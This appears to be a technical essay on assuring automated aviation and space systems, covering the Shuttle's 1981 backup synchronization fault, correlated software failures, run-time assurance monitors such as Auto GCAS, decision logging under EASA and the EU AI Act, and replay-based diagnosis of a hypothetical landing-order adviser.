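The Shuttle's designers had the same problem with time. Garman's example is a command to fire explosive charges on the first cycle after 3:00. A computer whose clock read 3:00.001 would fire at once, while one whose clock read 2:59.999 would wait for the next cycle. The computers therefore took the time from the next entry in a list of scheduled tasks, which was identical in all four, instead of reading their clocks.

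### The launch attempt of April 1981

Four identical programs could all fail together, so in 1976 NASA decided to put different software on the fifth computer. IBM wrote the primary software and Rockwell wrote the backup. The backup stayed up to date by monitoring the primary's requests for data, each of which was due in a particular cycle. If a request came at any other time, the backup stopped using those data lines so that a failing primary couldn't corrupt it.

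On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first Shuttle's scheduled launch, the crew could not synchronize the backup with the primary. The experts at first suspected the backup, because the primary had been running for almost 30 hours without a visible problem.

The fault arose when the first primary computer started. It had to choose a time, slightly in the future, to begin its regular tasks. If its task list was empty, as it should have been, it would read its clock. But about two years earlier, programmers had switched to a shared routine that left an entry in the list. A year later they lengthened a delay in that routine to prevent a possible overload, which pushed the entry further into the future. From then on, there was a 1-in-67 chance that the computer would treat its chosen start time as already past, and the operating system would then postpone the start by one cycle.

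On the launch vehicle, nearly every task ran one cycle late in all four primary computers. A few tasks, including the requests for commands from Mission Control, didn't depend on the chosen time and stayed on schedule. Those requests appeared one cycle early to the backup, so it stopped using two of the four groups of data lines.

A vote among the primary computers would not have detected the fault, because all four had the same timing. Restarting them cleared it, and the Shuttle flew two days later. Engineers identified the full cause about eight hours after launch. The same fault had apparently occurred in a laboratory about four months earlier, but a second attempt would almost always have succeeded, and it was easy to blame the test equipment.

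The backup exposed a real error in the primary, though Garman says the error did not endanger the flight. The backup also made the whole system more complicated. Garman reports that his colleagues still argued over whether it had raised overall reliability, although almost everyone on the primary side felt more comfortable having it.

### Why different programs still fail together

Identical copies of a program share all its mistakes, as the UK's flight-planning system showed in 2023. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, cites similar experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry is a fault shared by every copy and the established defence is to use different designs.

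Programs with different designs disagree more often, even when both are right, because they may round differently, use different approximations or break ties differently. Two sound landing-order programs could recommend different but equally good orders. A voter therefore needs a wider tolerance, which lets more real faults through.

Writing the programs separately doesn't make their failures independent either. In an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a missile-defence decision. The researchers ran each program on a million random cases. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

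A model by Eckhardt and Lee from 1985 explains how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Some cases are simply harder than others. Suppose 1% of cases are hard, each program fails on a tenth of those, and no program fails on the rest. Then:

- One program fails on 1% × 10% = 1 case in 1,000.
- If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 case in 1,000,000.
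- They actually fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% = 1 case in 10,000.

Joint failures of the two programs are still ten times rarer than failures of a single program, but assuming that the programs fail independently would overstate the benefit of the second one a hundredfold.

The Shuttle's two programs also shared their requirements, programming language and compiler, and an error in any of these could have affected both. For learned components, the shared element is likely to be the training data. If two companies trained their networks on the same ten years of landing records, both networks would probably perform poorly in any emergency missing from those records.

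### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

Run-time assurance doesn't need a second program that can do the whole job. It needs one that can keep the system safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the architecture, which in its simplest form works like this:

1. A complex controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes an action.
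2. A monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If the backup could still reach safety from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, a simple, verified backup takes control.
5. The backup returns control when the system meets a stated condition.

The third step is the switching condition, and it has to look beyond the present moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can save it. If the car has speed v, can brake at a rate a and is a distance d from the wall, the backup can still stop it only if

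v²/(2a) ≤ d

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor has to act while at least that distance remains, however good the complex controller's record is.

For an aircraft the condition has two parts. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a version that amounts to

h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T, and h_b(x(T)) ≥ 0

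Here x(t) is the predicted state after t seconds under the backup. The function h is zero or more while the aircraft stays within its limits, and h_b is zero or more when the aircraft has reached a state that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as level flight. The backup must keep the aircraft within its limits throughout and bring it to such a state.

Engineers can calculate the set of recoverable states in advance or have the monitor simulate the backup during flight. Calculating in advance leaves the monitor little to compute, but it becomes intractable for complicated vehicles. Simulation is more practical for them, although Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

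This architecture suits learned components because the safety proof covers the monitor and backup and does not depend on how the complex controller behaves, so developers can retrain the controller without repeating the proof. Checking an answer is also much easier than finding one. Ten aircraft have over 3.6 million possible landing orders, but a monitor can check one order for fuel emergencies and safe spacing in a few dozen steps. If the order fails, the backup could land emergencies first and the other aircraft in order of arrival.

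Drawing on work with Littlewood, Rushby estimates that the chance of an unsafe failure is at most the complex system's chance of failing multiplied by the chance that the monitor contains any fault. If the complex system fails on one decision in 10,000 and the monitor has a 1% chance of containing a fault, that chance is at most one in a million. Multiplication works here because a monitor with no faults doesn't fail on any case. It overstated the benefit of two fallible programs because both tend to fail on the same hard cases. The estimate holds only if the monitor's requirements cover the danger and its inputs are correct.

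Run-time assurance doesn't make the complex controller repeatable. If the controller outputs a slightly different action on a second run, the monitor may accept one action and reject the other, and the final actions will then differ more than the controller's outputs did. Singletary and colleagues soften the switch to the backup by blending its command with the primary command, gradually increasing the backup's share as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights of a modified F-16, their system kept the aircraft within every limit, even when the pilot tried to break one. The flights tested the system on a human pilot's commands, so they are only indirect evidence about learned controllers.

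### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-established example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. The pilot is the complex controller. The monitor continually predicts the aircraft's recovery path and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the backup takes over as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.

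In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell about 9,000 feet in under ten seconds, while an instructor in another jet shouted at the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system therefore stays off during landings and air-to-air refuelling, and when a part it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

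To avoid interfering, the recovery has to start later than an alert pilot would act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground from many angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could succeed.

Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS*, with fleet figures from about 2019, says the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Israel would soon install it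 on its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* describes similar plans for two Navy aircraft types.

The Air Force Safety Center lists three saves for the F-22, while Lockheed Martin regards only one as definite, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) describes one disputed case in which the pilot heard the warning and pulled up before the system took control.

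The record is impressive even by a cautious count, but the problem suits this architecture unusually well because the ground doesn't move, the map is known in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

### Keeping an answer until another is clearly better

A monitor that returns control as soon as the danger passes may have to take it back a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues call this rapid switching chatter and note that it can wear out equipment. One way to prevent it is hysteresis, which requires a clear margin before an answer changes. The car's backup might start braking when the spare distance reaches zero and release the brakes only when it exceeds 20 metres.

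The same idea stops the adviser from switching back and forth between two landing orders that are almost equally good. In this invented example, the adviser starts with order A and compares it with order B every ten seconds.

| Time (seconds) | Delay that B would save (seconds) | Choice with no margin | Choice with a 30-second margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | A | A |
| 10 | 6 | B | A |
| 20 | −2 | A | A |
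| 30 | 9 | B | A |
| 40 | 18 | B | A |
| 50 | 27 | B | A |
| 60 | 36 | B | B |

Adding a margin reduces the adviser's changes of recommendation from three to one, but that change comes half a minute after B has permanently become the better order. A larger margin prevents more back-and-forth changes but delays warranted ones for longer. If B's advantage had stopped growing at 27 seconds, the adviser would have kept recommending the worse order indefinitely.

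The margin should be slightly larger than the noise in the comparison. If random error moves the difference between A and B by up to 10 seconds either way, a margin of 11 seconds stops noise alone from causing a switch between equally good orders. Urgent reasons should bypass the margin, so that a fuel emergency changes the order at once.

Hysteresis can also make healthy channels disagree. Suppose one of three computers restarts at 50 seconds and has no record of the previous choice. All three have the same traffic picture, but the restarted computer picks B while the other two keep A. It has to copy the current choice from the others before it rejoins the vote.

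### False alarms, missing fallbacks and late monitors

A monitor can do harm by acting when it shouldn't. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn off Auto GCAS.

NASA has developed a ground collision avoidance system that could protect light aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle*, tested it in over 60,000 simulated conditions, and it prevented a crash in 98.45% of them. In a separate study, they ran it on data from more than 8,000 real Cessna 172 flights around Van Nuys airport in California. It would have taken control unnecessarily at least once on 34.05% of those flights, mostly near airports.

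*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few nuisance activations in 53 test flights with another version of the NASA software. That is encouraging, but 53 flights can't show that the rate is low enough. If one flight in 100,000 needs saving, a system that acts needlessly on one flight in 1,000 would produce 100 false recoveries for every real one. LeClair and colleagues note that operators often ignore or disable systems that raise too many false alarms.

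Some decisions have no safe fallback. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Rushby argues that there was no truly safe way to fly once the autopilot disconnected, only the standard advice to hold pitch and thrust steady. Software could have done that too, but nobody could have verified that it was safe, as they can for a pull-up.

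Designers often make a person the fallback, and *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) points out that current safety assurance relies on this. AIAA adds that aerospace systems still depend largely on people to handle failures that nobody planned for. A controller could easily take over from the adviser when four aircraft are waiting, but might not manage with twenty in a storm, which is also when the adviser is most likely to need replacing.

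A fallback can be safe and still fail at the task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a monitor kept a simulated car safe but did not keep its mission on course when the high-level commands were faulty. Likewise, a landing-order monitor that checked only spacing and fuel would accept an order that needlessly delayed one airliner by an hour.

Heavy load can slow the monitor as well. In the car example, each tenth of a second of delay at 20 metres a second uses up 2 metres. If a busy processor delays the monitor by half a second, the car needs 50 metres instead of 40. The switching condition should include the monitor's worst-case delay t:

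vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between quick checks, which tend to be cautious and intervene early, and more exact ones, which take more computing. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) does most of the computing before the flight, using simulations to prepare a statistical monitor that doesn't need to predict the flight path in the air. The monitor's alerts are calibrated estimates, so they don't guarantee safety.

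If the monitor shares a busy computer with the adviser, late verdicts will trigger the backup more often in the evening than in the morning. The same traffic picture could then get the adviser's order at one time and the backup's at another, purely because of load. The simplest protection is to give the monitor its own processor and have the backup take over if no verdict arrives in time.

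## When a changed answer must be explained, and what must be recorded

When the landing-order adviser changes a landing sequence it gave a minute ago, or a backup takes over from it, the controller will want to know why. Aviation and space agencies already require pilots and engineers to explain deviations from a rule or plan, and these requirements suggest what a machine's designers should provide.

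### What pilots and engineers owe

*Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR, 14 CFR 91.3) allows a pilot in the United States to break a flight rule in an emergency, but only as far as the emergency requires. If the FAA asks, the pilot must then justify doing so in a written report.

Another regulation, 14 CFR 91.123 (eCFR, *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*), covers clearances, which are a controller's permission to fly a particular route or altitude. A pilot may deviate from a clearance in an emergency or to follow a command from the aircraft's collision warning system, TCAS, but must tell the controller as soon as possible. A pilot who broke no rule but received priority in an emergency must send a detailed report within 48 hours if the air traffic facility's manager asks.

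The FAA added the part about collision warnings in 1995. *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995) explains that controllers plan on pilots keeping to their clearances, so they need to know quickly when one has not. The pilots' union feared that "as soon as possible" would push crews to use the radio when they should be looking for the other aircraft. The FAA kept the wording but said the notice is due once the pilot has reached safety, not before the manoeuvre. For less urgent changes, the FAA expects pilots in a landing sequence to tell the controller if they would rather do something else, such as fly a full circle to leave more space (*ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*).

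NASA wants departures from its requirements explained in advance. Under *NPR 8715.3E*, projects must meet every requirement unless someone formally grants relief. For software, NASA calls this relief a "deviation" if the project gets it before the requirement comes under formal change control, and a "waiver" if it gets it later. (For the adviser, "deviation" still means an output outside its tolerance.) An older version of NASA's software handbook recommends that the local safety organisation assess the risk before approval. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the board that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia recommended that an independent authority be responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them.

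These rules have the same four parts.

| Norm | Permission to depart from it | Account owed | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight rules | Emergency that needs immediate action | Written report, on request | FAA |
| Clearance | Emergency or collision warning | Notice as soon as possible | Controller |
| NASA requirement | Formal approval | Documented request, in advance | Technical Authority |

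A pilot who correctly follows a collision warning must still report it, because the controller needs the information. The adviser should likewise report changes to its answer even when they are correct. If it moves an aircraft with a fuel emergency to the front, it should tell the controller that the order has changed and why.

### Explanations for investigators and for controllers

EASA separates explanations by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers and investigators, who need to understand how a model behaves. Operational explainability is for the people using the system, such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers.

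How much explanation users need depends on the system's authority. For a Level 1A system, such as a better traffic display, existing design rules are enough. At Level 1B, users need enough explanation to decide whether to accept a recommendation. One of EASA's examples at this level is an improved final approach sequence, much like the adviser's. A fully autonomous system has no user to inform, but investigators still need its records.

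EASA gives operational explanations five attributes. The examples are invented.

| Attribute | What EASA asks for | Example for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | A clear and unambiguous form | "Flight 12 first: low fuel" |
| Relevance | Enough information to judge whether the decision is appropriate | The fuel figure and where it came from |
| Level of abstraction | Detail that suits the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust | One line in a storm, a full comparison on a quiet morning |
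| Timeliness | Timing that suits the urgency, with more detail on request | The reason appears together with the new order |
| Validity | A valid explanation for each relevant output | Low fuel really was why the order changed |

EASA describes how applicants might meet the first four but offers no method for validity. This is a serious gap, because a clear, relevant and prompt explanation that is false could do more harm than no explanation. A good explanation also won't always increase trust. EASA points out that a warning that the system is malfunctioning should not make users trust it more.

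### Decisions that can't wait for an explanation

EASA wants the crew to know before a system lowers the landing gear, because the change affects how the aircraft flies and could startle them. In time-critical situations, however, EASA sees no benefit in explaining in real time. A 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read at four words a second. Automatic ground collision avoidance doesn't leave that much time, so its explanation has to come later, as a pilot's does after a collision warning.

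The same limit applies to automatic checks. According to an article in Aerospace America, AIAA's magazine, a planning decision due in seconds allows a fuller check than a perception decision due in milliseconds.

Training can explain some of a system's actions in advance, which EASA calls latent explainability. A pilot trained on ground collision avoidance doesn't need a message to understand a sudden climb. This works only if the system is repeatable. If the same situation sometimes produced a different action, the pilot would infer the wrong reason for it from their training.

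The adviser has more time, so it could show a short reason with every change and, except in an emergency, keep the old order on the screen until the controller has seen the new one. A fuller explanation can wait until after the shift if the system saved the necessary data when it made the change.

### What EXP-09 asks for

EASA's objective EXP-09 covers this data. Applicants should provide a way to record and retrieve whatever is necessary to explain, after operations, how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user. EASA expects the records to have three uses:

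- The organisation using the system monitors the safety of its own operations.
- The applicant looks for problems in service, such as inputs drifting away from the operational design domain.
- Official investigators reconstruct accidents and serious incidents in order to prevent more of them, not to assign blame.

EASA also sets out anticipated means of compliance, which are ways it expects applicants could meet the objective. Recording should start automatically by the time the system begins operating and continue for as long as it operates. For routine monitoring, the records should be enough to detect deviations from expected behaviour, establish the nature, time and severity of each one, and follow trends. They should also let an analyst reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it.

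Suppose the adviser moves an aircraft from second to fifth in the landing order at 18:42. The nature of the deviation is a change among the next aircraft to land, and its severity might be six minutes of extra delay. The sequence would include the radar reports and landing orders from the preceding minutes. The trend might be that the number of such moves has doubled since last month.

Accident records should also show when communication between the user and the system was degraded, which may mean saving voice recordings or images of the controller's workstation. Airborne systems need a crashworthy memory that keeps its data for a long time without power. In all cases, the people entitled to the records need the tools to make them readable. EASA says it is often better to send the data to a separate recorder than to have the AI system store it. For the adviser, a separate recorder would also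 keep a growing log from affecting later answers.

These expectations focus on the system's inputs and outputs. EXP-09 does not list the software version, the settings or the state of the random-number generator. An investigator with only the inputs and outputs might see that the same traffic picture produced two different landing orders, but be unable to rerun either decision.

### A sufficient record for the adviser

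Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes being able to replay a decision from being able to judge it. In one example, a fraud-detection system gives a payment a risk score of 0.72 and lets it through because human review starts at 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, a replay will only produce 0.72 again. To judge the decision, investigators also need to know the threshold and why it was set there.

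Solozobov proposes a standard record covering the context, logic and quality of each decision, its links to other systems, any human override, and timing. He developed it for financial systems and assesses it by analysis, not by trying it in real investigations, so it is useful mainly as a checklist. Adapted to the adviser, it might look like this:

| Item | What to save | What it helps to establish |
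|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The full text that reached the model, including the date, the previous order and any notes | Whether the case really was the same |
| Expected answer | The reference order, its source and the tolerance | Whether the answer deviated, and by how much |
| Version | Model parameters, server software, kernels and type of GPU | Whether an update or a different computer changed the answer |
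| Settings | Temperature, deterministic mode and switching margin | Whether someone changed the configuration |
| Random state | The seed and starting state for the request | Whether chance played a part |
| Output | The landing order, the text that led to it and the leading scores | Whether two orders were nearly tied |
| Confidence | The stated confidence and any flags from the monitors | Whether the system gave a warning |
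| Human override | What the controller did instead, when, and any reason given | Whether a person changed the outcome |
| Timing | When each input arrived and the answer left | Which information was available |

Timing is easy to get wrong when several computers contribute to the record. If the radar computer's clock runs a tenth of a second ahead, a report that the adviser used may appear to have arrived after the adviser answered. ISO/IEC's draft logging standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), would require developers to justify the accuracy of their timestamps.

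The override entry is also limited because, as Solozobov notes, a record alone can't show whether a review was real or ceremonial. Recording how long the controller took would help a little, since someone who accepts a twenty-aircraft order in half a second probably hasn't read it.

A repeatable system needs a smaller record. On an ordinary server, other airports' requests can change the adviser's arithmetic, so an exact replay would require a record of how the server grouped all the requests at every token. If the server has a proven batch-invariant mode, the adviser's makers can save one request without recording the others processed alongside it.

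### How storage and review grow with traffic

Suppose the adviser serves 50 airports and makes 50,000 decisions a day, each with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. An invented but plausible record would take up:

- 16 kilobytes for the input
- 4 kilobytes for the output text
- 160 kilobytes for the 20 leading scores at each token (1,000 × 20 × 8 bytes)
- 1 kilobyte for everything else

That is 181 kilobytes per decision, about 9 gigabytes a day or 3.3 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The amount of storage depends much more on what the makers save than on the number of decisions. If they saved the score of every token in a vocabulary of 128,000, at two bytes each, they would need 256 megabytes per decision and 12.8 terabytes a day. The model might take 16 gigabytes, but they would save it only once per version.

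Storage can grow faster than traffic. If the adviser issues an order for every arrival, doubling the traffic doubles the number of decisions and may also double the number of aircraft listed in each input. The inputs would then need up to four times the space.

Reviewers' time is a much tighter limit than disk space. If 1% of 50,000 daily decisions deviate from the expected answer and each deviation takes ten minutes to review, the 500 reviews take 83 hours a day, or about ten full-time reviewers. Saving only the deviations would reduce storage but not the review work.

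| Method | New storage per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Save every decision in full | 3.3 terabytes | Most of the data is never useful |
| Save only deviations | 33 gigabytes | Nothing to compare them with |
| Save deviations, a random 1% of decisions and a 1-kilobyte summary of the rest | About 84 gigabytes | Most ordinary decisions can't be replayed |

Recording only deviations requires choosing the right trigger in advance, but according to the ISO/IEC draft, nobody can fully know what is important to log until a system is running. If the adviser and its reference make the same mistake, no deviation appears and the system saves nothing. Analysts who later tighten the tolerance can't go back and find the cases that the old one missed. They also can't tell whether deviations are more common under certain conditions, because they have no record of the other decisions. If forty deviations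 occurred in crosswinds, for example, analysts couldn't check whether crosswinds were present in most decisions that month.

This method also falls short of EASA's expectation that recording continues throughout operation. ISO/IEC's draft is more permissive, allowing continuous, scheduled or triggered logging if developers base the choice on risk and justify it. It also warns that logging can slow a system down, and raises the question of what the system will do when its log memory is full. Triggered recording could be a problem here, because the system would have more to log on a busy evening with more deviations.

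A good compromise for the adviser is to save all records for 30 days, which takes about 270 gigabytes, and then keep only those listed in the last row of the table. Investigators would have the full sequence around any recent deviation, and the random sample would preserve a baseline. The makers should keep all records from any period under investigation.

### Who sets the expected answer and the tolerance

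Pilots don't issue their own clearances, and the Columbia board didn't want projects to approve their own waivers. The adviser's makers have a similar conflict of interest, because a wide tolerance makes their product look more reliable. EASA lets the applicant decide how much explanation each output needs. It would be safer for the air traffic organisation to set the tolerance with the makers' advice, and to require a documented reason for any later change.

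The choice of reference also determines how often the adviser appears to deviate. The adviser would constantly deviate from the order of arrival, because its job is to improve on that order. The adviser's previous version is a better reference for detecting unexpected changes, but every corrected mistake would count as a deviation. The controller's final decision is useful for later review, but it comes too late to trigger an immediate explanation, and the controller may have been wrong.

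No single reference is enough for deciding when a changed answer must be explained. Firm requirements, such as putting a fuel emergency first, need no tolerance. For ordinary traffic, the adviser could compare each new order with the previous one and explain any swap among the next four aircraft. Each record should state which reference and tolerance applied.

A narrow tolerance can produce so many trivial alerts that controllers overlook the serious ones. Suppose 50 of the day's 50,000 decisions contain a serious fault. If the trigger catches 45 of them but also flags 455 harmless changes, only 9% of the alerts matter. Each airport would get about ten alerts a day, about nine of them harmless, and controllers might soon stop reading the alerts. A wider tolerance might catch 35 of the faults and flag only 100 harmless changes. The share of alerts that matter would rise to 26%, but missed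 faults would triple, from 5 to 15.

Giving the trigger better information can avoid some of this trade-off. Over about two years in the early 1990s, TCAS directed pilots in 16 encounters to cross through each other's altitudes, although controllers had already separated them safely. The software detected that the aircraft were closing fast but had no information that they would level off 1,000 feet apart. The FAA required airlines to install revised logic by the end of 1994, and said the new logic would not have issued a crossing command in any of the 16 encounters.

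The adviser's trigger could likewise account for planned runway changes, so that it doesn't raise an alert every time one reorders the queue. The adviser should still display the reason for the new order. It can also alert the controller immediately to any change that affects the next few landings, and send the rest to an analyst to review the next day.

### Logging and explanation under the EU's AI Act

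Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article does not require the logs to contain enough data to replay each decision, so EXP-09 is the more detailed guide for aviation.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 12 and the related requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

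Article 12 affects aviation mainly through the sector's own rules. When the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including those on logging. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, earlier than the requirements themselves. EASA wrote its current proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the same requirements.

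The adviser's makers could not avoid these rules just by calling it an efficiency tool. Under the amended Act, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, but not if it is used solely for non-safety purposes such as service efficiency. An adviser that could put an aircraft with little fuel at the back of the queue would probably be a safety component.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on certain Annex III systems, if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The 2026 amendment did not postpone this article, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply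 until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

A passenger whose flight the adviser moved down the queue could not rely on Article 86, because Annex III does not list air traffic control, although a pilot might eventually be able to use it if an airline rejected them on the advice of a recruitment system.

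## How to find the cause of a changed answer and check the explanation

With a good record, an engineer can run a decision again, change one thing about it and see whether the answer changes. This is the most dependable way to find out why the landing-order adviser moved an aircraft, because it doesn't rely on anybody's account of the reasons, including the adviser's own. The procedure has five steps:

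1. Replay the recorded decision several times.
2. If the replays don't match the record, look for the cause in load, hardware, timing or missing data.
3. If they do match, pick a baseline, which is a similar case that got the expected answer, and list every difference between the two records.
4. Restore the differences one at a time until the old answer returns.
5. Apply the difference that brought the old answer back to the baseline case, and check that it produces the new answer by itself.

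### When the replay does not match the record

If the replays give different answers, something on the test computer still varies, such as the random seed. If they all give the same answer but it differs from the recorded one, the original run had some condition that the replays lack. The engineer can then test the possible causes one at a time.

| Suspect | Test | Sign that it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
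| Load | Replay alongside 1, 10 and 100 other requests | The recorded answer returns at some loads |
| Hardware | Replay on each type of GPU in service | It returns on one type only |
| Timing | Deliver the radar reports in each order that the clocks' errors allow | It returns with one order |
| Missing data | Compare the text that reaches the model with the saved text | The texts differ, for example in the date |

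A deterministic server mode largely rules out rounding differences caused by server load. Without one, a rare change in the answer can be hard to reproduce. If load changes the answer in 8 runs out of 1,000, an engineer needs about 370 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the change at least once. Checking the saved scores is quicker. If they show that two landing orders were almost tied, and replays at some loads produce the recorded order, then the choice came from rounding and no fact about the traffic explains it.

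Missing data is a particular problem when the adviser gets information from other services, because a replay needs their original replies. Solozobov proposed a six-part record and compared how much of it different kinds of system can fill in. A system of fixed rules supplies five parts by design, while agents that delegate work to one another can't fully supply any.

Even a carefully built replay can differ from the original run. NASA's Perseverance rover has mostly managed its own schedule on Mars since October 2023, moving activities when, for example, an earlier one runs late. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator on Earth that uses parts of the real flight software and starts from data the rover has sent back. But the simulator relies on predicted temperatures and a predicted battery charge, and its activities don't take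 exactly as long as the real ones, so it can reschedule at different moments than the rover did. Engineers therefore also use the rover's telemetry to reconstruct the schedule it actually followed.

### An aircraft drops from second to fourth

Suppose the adviser places Flight 12 second at 18:40 and fourth at 18:42. In between, the main computer fails and a spare of the same type takes over. The engineer replays both decisions and reproduces each one exactly, then compares their records and finds four differences.

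| Item | At 18:40 | At 18:42 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Eight aircraft | Nine aircraft |
| Model version | Release 4 | Release 5 |
| Settings | Switching margin of 30 seconds | Switching margin of 20 seconds |
| Memory | Old notes | Notes rewritten at 18:41 |

The engineer starts from the 18:42 decision each time and restores a single item to its earlier value.

| Item restored | Flight 12's place |
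|---|---|
| None | Fourth |
| Input | Fourth |
| Model version | Fourth |
| Settings | Fourth |
| Memory | Second |

The new notes were necessary for the drop. To check that they were also sufficient, the engineer reruns the 18:40 decision with them, and Flight 12 again falls to fourth. If the rewriting changed 16 notes and only one is faulty, the engineer can find it in four more runs by restoring half of the notes, then half of those that could still be at fault, and so on. The faulty note calls for extra space behind heavy aircraft, but it has lost its condition that the air must be calm, so it applied to Flight 12, which was following a heavy aircraft on a windy evening.

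The baseline should be the most similar case that got the expected answer. A case from last month might differ in a hundred ways, most of them irrelevant, and the engineer would have to test them all.

If the adviser isn't deterministic, the engineer has to run each row several times and compare how often each answer appears. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of investigation for language models. In one case, the model Gemma answered that a function in a short program would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" didn't act as a maximum. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the software renamed the inputs "a" and "b". A full investigation involved 5 to 15 such experiments and cost one or two dollars.

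### Two changes that matter only together

Suppose instead that both records had the same notes and settings, and that the adviser keeps its current order unless another would save more than 30 seconds. The alternative order puts Flight 12 fourth. The table gives the adviser's estimate of the time that order would save.

| | Release 4 | Release 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight aircraft | 20 seconds: stays second | 28 seconds: stays second |
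| Nine aircraft | 27 seconds: stays second | 35 seconds: drops to fourth |

Restoring either the old release or the old traffic puts Flight 12 back in second place. An engineer who stops after the first successful test will therefore blame the update if they restored the release first, or the ninth aircraft if they restored the traffic first. Applying each change separately to the baseline doesn't identify the cause either, because neither change moves Flight 12 by itself. Step 5 of the procedure would at least show that the explanation is suspect, because the suspected cause would not produce the drop in the baseline case.

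The new release adds 8 seconds and the ninth aircraft adds 7. These effects simply add together, and they interact only because the adviser acts when the total crosses a threshold. Any system that ranks options or applies limits has thresholds, so engineers should expect such interactions often.

A one-at-a-time search does worse in the opposite case. If each change added 12 seconds, either alone would push the saving past 30. Restoring one would leave Flight 12 in fourth place because of the other, so the search would find no cause.

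The engineer can fix this by testing combinations of differences. Four differences have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so the engineer can run them all. Twenty differences have more than a million, but testing each one alone and every pair takes 210 runs. Those runs will miss a cause that requires three differences at once.

Old records can suggest which combinations to try. NIST explains a classification by looking for combinations of features that are present in one class and absent or rare outside it. If 38 of the adviser's last 40 unexpected drops involved both Release 5 and nine or more aircraft, and few of its ordinary decisions did, that combination is a good one to try first. This is only a correlation, so the engineer still needs the replays.

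### Why not second?

A controller who sees Flight 12 in fourth place will probably ask why it isn't second. A contrastive explanation answers this kind of question, about why a system gave one output and not another. Unlike the engineer's finding about the notes, it describes what would go wrong if the adviser gave the expected answer.

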